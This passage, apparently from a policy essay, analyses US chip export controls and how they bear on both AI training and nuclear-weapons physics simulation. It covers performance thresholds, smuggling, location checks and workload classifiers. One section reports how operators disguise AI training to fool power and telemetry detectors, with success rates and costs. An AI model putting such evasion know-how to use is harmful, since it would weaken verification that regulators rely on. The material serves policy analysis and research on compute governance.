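| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 40 | 333 | 13 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 33 | 85 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 1.3 | 222 | 0.3 |

The same amount of TPP can therefore include from 0.3 to 187 petaflops of native double precision, a range of about 650 to one. With Frontier's chips, a data centre could rent out nearly twice the supercomputer threshold without exceeding the new limit. The supercomputer control depends on where the machine is, so it wouldn't apply either if the data centre were in a country without an arms embargo.

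Another part of the rule narrows this gap. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now interprets its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China as covering any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing. A Chinese company could therefore rent those 187 petaflops only in a data centre where they made up no more than half of the computing. BIS also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. The new section does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

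The threshold limits the speed of the hardware a customer can access, but not how long the customer can use it. A language model would take so long to train on 750 H100s that it might be out of date by the time it was finished. But physicists are used to waiting weeks for a calculation, as Livermore's did for an early three-dimensional weapons simulation.

The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users. The law firms' summaries mention no similar exemption for science, so a Chinese weather company and a Chinese AI company face the same limit. The summaries describe several changes to section 744.23 but none to the supercomputer definition.

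### Which chips fall where

Some of the chips used for American weapons simulation fall below the AI measure. Sierra's GPU, the Nvidia V100, has a TPP of 125 × 16 = 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so it falls outside both bands. About 12,700 V100s, nearly three-quarters of the number in Sierra, would fit within the limits of the supercomputer definition. A foreign laboratory would have to buy them second-hand and use much more electricity than newer chips need, but it would already have working software for them.

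A chip maker could also design a new physics chip that stays under the AI limits by leaving out the low-precision matrix units. If it offered 37 teraflops of FP64, slightly more than the H200's general-purpose units, its TPP would be 2,368. On a die as large as the H200's, its performance density would be 2.9, about the same as the H20's. The 2023 limits don't cap its memory bandwidth, although the memory itself is under separate controls. No American company has an obvious reason to make such a chip, since AI customers wouldn't buy it.

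The AI chips at the other end of the range are slow at native double precision (FP64). The B300 has nearly nine times the TPP of an MI250X but about a seventieth of its FP64 speed. AMD's MI455X has a TPP of about 160,000 and 5 teraflops of FP64. BIS would presumptively deny a licence to sell either chip to China. This is the intended result for AI, but it does little to restrict weapons physics unless FP64 emulation turns out to work for many more codes than it does today.

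A single limit restricts both AI and physics when a chip is good at both. The H100 and the B200 exceed the limit of 4,800 only because of their AI formats, so a limit aimed at AI also restricts China's physicists. AMD's MI250X and MI300A would exceed it on double-precision (FP64) performance alone, with scores of about 6,125 and 7,850.

The rules make only a narrow exception for biology. According to vLex, BIS restricts general-purpose computers that contain advanced chips, but not specialised appliances such as DNA sequencers. A cluster that trains a protein model is a general-purpose computer, and its TPP is calculated the same way as that of a cluster that trains a chatbot. Molecular dynamics relies mainly on single precision, so the single-precision half of the supercomputer definition is a better measure for it than TPP.

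The AI rules can also affect companies that build chips for physics. From November 2026, factories need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Holland & Knight notes that designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorised, though BIS can still approve them individually. The rule could affect NextSilicon, an Israeli company whose accelerators Sandia is testing, but it is unclear whether its chip is covered or whether BIS has approved the company. BIS said in 2023 that its worldwide controls don't cover shipments into the United States, so a factory in Taiwan could probably still send the chips directly to an American laboratory. However, it might need a licence to send them to NextSilicon.

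## What could regulators do about hardware that serves both purposes?

A regulator could give chips separate scores for AI and physics. It could also base its rules on who uses a chip, what the chip is calculating or where it is, instead of on speed. Scale complicates all of these options, because companies train leading AI models on tens of thousands of chips or more, while useful weapons simulation needs far fewer. A rule that covers only large clusters can slow AI development and still leave a foreign weapons laboratory with plenty of hardware.

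### Separate limits for AI and physics

Regulators could give each chip one score for its speed in formats of 16 bits or fewer and another for its speed in native double precision (FP64). They could then let companies sell physics chips more freely than AI chips, or the reverse. Makers can produce such chips by slowing part of an existing design, as Nvidia did with the H800, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

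Hardly any current product would benefit if regulators let physics chips be sold more freely. AMD designed the MI430X for scientific customers, but its FP4 speed alone gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,800, more than seven times the main US limit of 4,800. Even CPUs now have AI features. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip that might need a full licence for export to China, and 13 Intel server CPUs that might need an expedited one.

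AMD could disable the MI430X's low-precision units, but its FP64 units could still run AI, because FP64 represents every 16-bit floating-point number exactly. The chip would still do 288 trillion FP64 operations per second, close to the 312 trillion FP16 operations per second of Nvidia's A100, which the first AI limit covered in 2022. A very fast physics chip is therefore a passable AI chip, and a rule that exempted physics chips would still need to limit FP64 performance.

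Regulators could allow freer sales of AI chips with little FP64 hardware, but such chips can emulate FP64 with their lower-precision units. Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), who work for Nvidia, report in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* that emulated matrix multiplication ran up to 2.3 times as fast as native FP64 on Nvidia's GB200, and up to 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, which has far less FP64 hardware. Their ADP software, which chooses how many low-precision slices to split each number into, adds less than 10 per cent to the running time. It falls back on native FP64 when emulation is unsuitable, but native FP64 would be very slow on a chip like the B300, which has little hardware for it.

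Mixed precision also weakens an FP64 limit, because ordinary CPUs can supply the double precision, as they did on Argonne's Aurora. But both techniques mainly help with large dense matrices, which dominate few of the programs that Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled, so an FP64 limit would still slow most hydrodynamics codes today. If programmers managed to rewrite those codes for low-precision units, the limit would no longer slow them, and nobody could recall the chips already abroad.

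Regulators could limit memory bandwidth, which software can't increase. But language models need bandwidth too, so this would restrict both uses. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, propose rules that combine speed with features of a chip's architecture. In their study, the range of predicted performance was up to 42.4 times narrower with combined measures than with theoretical speed alone. They use the approach to define gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI. Physics would be harder than gaming to separate from AI, because it shares more of AI's hardware needs.

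### Control by user and purpose

The Entity List and the conditions on H200 licences already restrict buyers and uses as well as chips. Such rules work only if officials can find out who uses a chip after the sale, including remote users. Export controls rely on this ability but do not provide it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, looked for restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government records, trade data and company records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of the chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025.

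These sums are small, but C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the total because it could count only chips that appear in the records. Supporters of a Senate bill cite at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. That figure covers all of Megaspeed's imports and does not measure diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that Nvidia's chief executive says Nvidia has counted every one of its GPUs there. Megaspeed sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration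 Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), so a chip can serve a Chinese customer without entering China.

Small leaks of chips matter more for physics than for AI. Nobody could train a leading model on 56 chips, but if they were all H100s, their combined FP64 peak would be about 3.8 petaflops, or 37 times the original speed target of ASCI, the US weapons-computing programme.

Determined buyers can get around export controls, as China's nuclear weapons academy did. But a buyer who can get only a few dozen chips at a time will struggle to build a large, uniform machine, and can't rely on the maker for repairs. Better enforcement could make large purchases even harder. The bill the Senate passed in May 2026 would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information.

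Regulators can control who uses the hardware more easily than what they use it for. A university with a valid licence can train a model and simulate a nuclear explosion on the same machine.

### Telling training from simulation

Training a model produces patterns in a chip's power and memory use that researchers can try to recognise. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, sorted neural networks by how they used the GPUs in an MIT cluster. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used similar readings to decide whether a chip was training a model.

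Both methods rely on readings from the operator's own system. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used an external probe to measure the current in one GPU's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) modelled a meter on the electricity supply to a whole data centre.

| Test | Data | Result without disguise | Non-AI work |
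|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs on one cluster | Up to 93% accuracy at telling 26 kinds of neural network apart | None |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from everything else | 185 runs, 65 of them scientific |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy at separating training, use of a trained model, and other work | 25 small tasks, such as Fourier transforms |
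| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use | At least 96% of training runs detected | Discussed as a cause of false alarms |

The scientific programs in these tests, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies that attract one another, were much simpler than a multiphysics weapons code.

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms at a physics centre where few jobs train models. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of other work. Suppose a centre runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which train models. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 training jobs and about 300 of the other 9,900, so about three in four alarms would be false. The centre could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

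A more basic problem with a meter for the whole building is that it can mistake other work for training. It detects training by its rhythm, as the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a quieter phase in which they exchange updates. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar rhythm also sets off their detector. A hydrodynamics code with time steps of about a second might therefore look like training.

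Operators can also disguise training. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguises when it had not seen that type before. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises they tried. Under the fourth, it caught only 48 to 88 per cent until they added a special rule.

Disguising AI training seems to make it less efficient than researchers once assumed. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested that an operator might make training look like ordinary use of a model by slowing the training by 20 per cent. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguises required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.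 A government might still accept the extra computing.

The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari's method requires chips that prevent the operator from tampering with their measurements, and an external probe requires the regulator to have access to the building.

Network traffic is another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a system of sealed taps that would record random samples of the data going in and out of AI chips. Installing taps on the links between individual chips would be very difficult, and taps between servers or racks reveal less.

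Inspectors could instead limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that no group could join a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as one of the most effective methods available with existing technology. But a useful physics simulation can fit inside a single group, so the limit would constrain AI far more than weapons work.

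Classifying workloads could help an AI agreement by letting a physics centre show that it isn't training large models. It would do little to control weapons simulation, because simulations of a car crash and of a weapon can both use hydrodynamics on a mesh. None of these tests measured whether such simulations can be told apart.

### Location checks

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a signal from a server in a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the two together have covered at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster. The chip also needs a secret key, so that no other machine can answer in its place.

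The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some protection against the diversion of advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", but did not insist on location tracking or remote shutdown. The mechanism could be a location signal or something as simple as regular inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced and that a year is too long. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the point about surprise inspections is sound.

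Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by 5 December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) link the push for stricter controls to a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

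The same bill would also include the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Blackwell generation includes both the B200 and the B300, which have very different FP64 speeds.

Chip makers have given conflicting accounts of whether chips can be tracked. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond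 to requests for comment.

Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company introduced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can show where each GPU is. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers could choose whether to install it and that it couldn't switch a chip off.

In November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. At the end of that month it extended the requirement to all non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* connects this step to the new US rule on remote access.

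TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not announced penalties for customers who refuse. For comparison, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) estimates that Nvidia has sold about two million H200s alone.

Location checks make diversion easier to detect, but they don't distinguish between chips used for AI and chips used for physics. They also don't cover older chips that lack the function, which are still good enough for much physics. Some customers worry that any remote function could become a back door. A check in which the chip only answers a signal is less risky than a remote off switch, and the committee's version of the act did not require an off switch.

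Other built-in functions could target AI more directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that work at full speed within a fixed group but have only slow links outside it, and an alternative with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips. Either design would hamper the largest AI training runs, but also the largest physics simulations, which need fast networks too.

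### What the laboratories could ask for

The US laboratories once paid chip companies to work on energy efficiency, and they could pay for secure location checks or protected usage readings in the same way. Public money already supports related research. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are functions built into chips to help enforce rules on AI (Petrie and colleagues, 2025, cited in Gargiulo and Kulp).

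The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, may gain influence over chip regulation without buying any chips. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act directed the Commerce Department to consult the Secretary of Energy before setting the requirement.

The laboratories' purchases alone probably would not put functions such as location checks into every exported chip. Energy efficiency was easier to ask for because every large customer pays for electricity. Location checks are less useful to an honest customer, although Nvidia has made its software more attractive by including reports on heat, faults and power use. Los Alamos's order for its Mission supercomputer is also tiny compared with the orders of the largest AI companies. Nvidia extended its tracking requirement three days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing, which suggests that the threat of legislation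 influenced the company more than any laboratory's order could.

However, unlike extra FP64 hardware, these functions would not require a maker to sacrifice AI speed. A laboratory could pay for the first version and let the maker include it in every chip. The weapons laboratories could not let their classified machines report to an outside server, but they could test the functions on unclassified machines such as Livermore's Tuolumne.

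The laboratories could also provide the data that workload classification lacks. They have physics codes, AI models and large machines with detailed power records. They could run their open proxy applications and some AI training on the same machine, then publish the readings. This would cost little and wouldn't need a chip maker's consent.

### Lost sales and research budgets

Chip companies argue that export controls reduce the income that pays for research, including research the laboratories rely on. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. It has since told investors to expect nothing from China and stopped selling the H200 there. Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race* reports that AMD estimated the restrictions would cost it $1.5–1.8 billion in sales in 2025. That is about a fifth of what AMD expected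 to sell in one quarter.

Lost sales in China could lead Nvidia to spend less on research. In its financial year to January 2025, the company spent about 11 cents on research for every dollar of data-centre sales. If it lost $9.6 billion of sales a year in China, four times the quarterly figure, and cut research in proportion, the cut would be about $1.1 billion a year. That is more than twice what the US government spent on all five rounds of exascale research contracts. But Nvidia could accept lower profits instead of cutting research in proportion. *Chips, China, and Choke Points* (2025), a law-journal article, goes further and warns that American policy risks "devastating" the domestic chip industry.

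Supporters of controls reply that demand exceeds supply, so a company can sell elsewhere any chips it doesn't sell to China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) said American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips in 2025. The Institute for Progress, which supports controls, put Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20 at more than 1.3 million chips, worth over $16 billion. That is about 9 per cent of the American number of chips.

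These figures show that the American market is much larger than the Chinese one, but they do not show that it could absorb every chip. The argument is strongest when memory and factory capacity are scarce, because a chip for China then uses parts that could go into a chip for an American customer. It is weaker for chips already finished, especially those, like the H20, that Nvidia slowed to meet export limits.

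Nvidia's lobbying complicates both sides' arguments. In 2025 the company led opposition to the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. If those customers would have bought every chip anyway, the act would have cost Nvidia little, so the company presumably expected to lose some sales or objected to the paperwork. But in December 2026 its chief executive told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies.

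The number of chips at stake depends heavily on the rules in force at the time. In January 2026, CNAS calculated that the new cap would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s. It assumed that American customers had received 85 per cent of two million H200s, and the cap was half of that amount. Nvidia stopped selling the chips before the end of the year.

The laboratories would suffer most if a company short of money cancelled products for small markets, such as GPUs with fast double precision. That has not happened so far. AMD and Nvidia both announced new scientific GPUs while the controls were in force.
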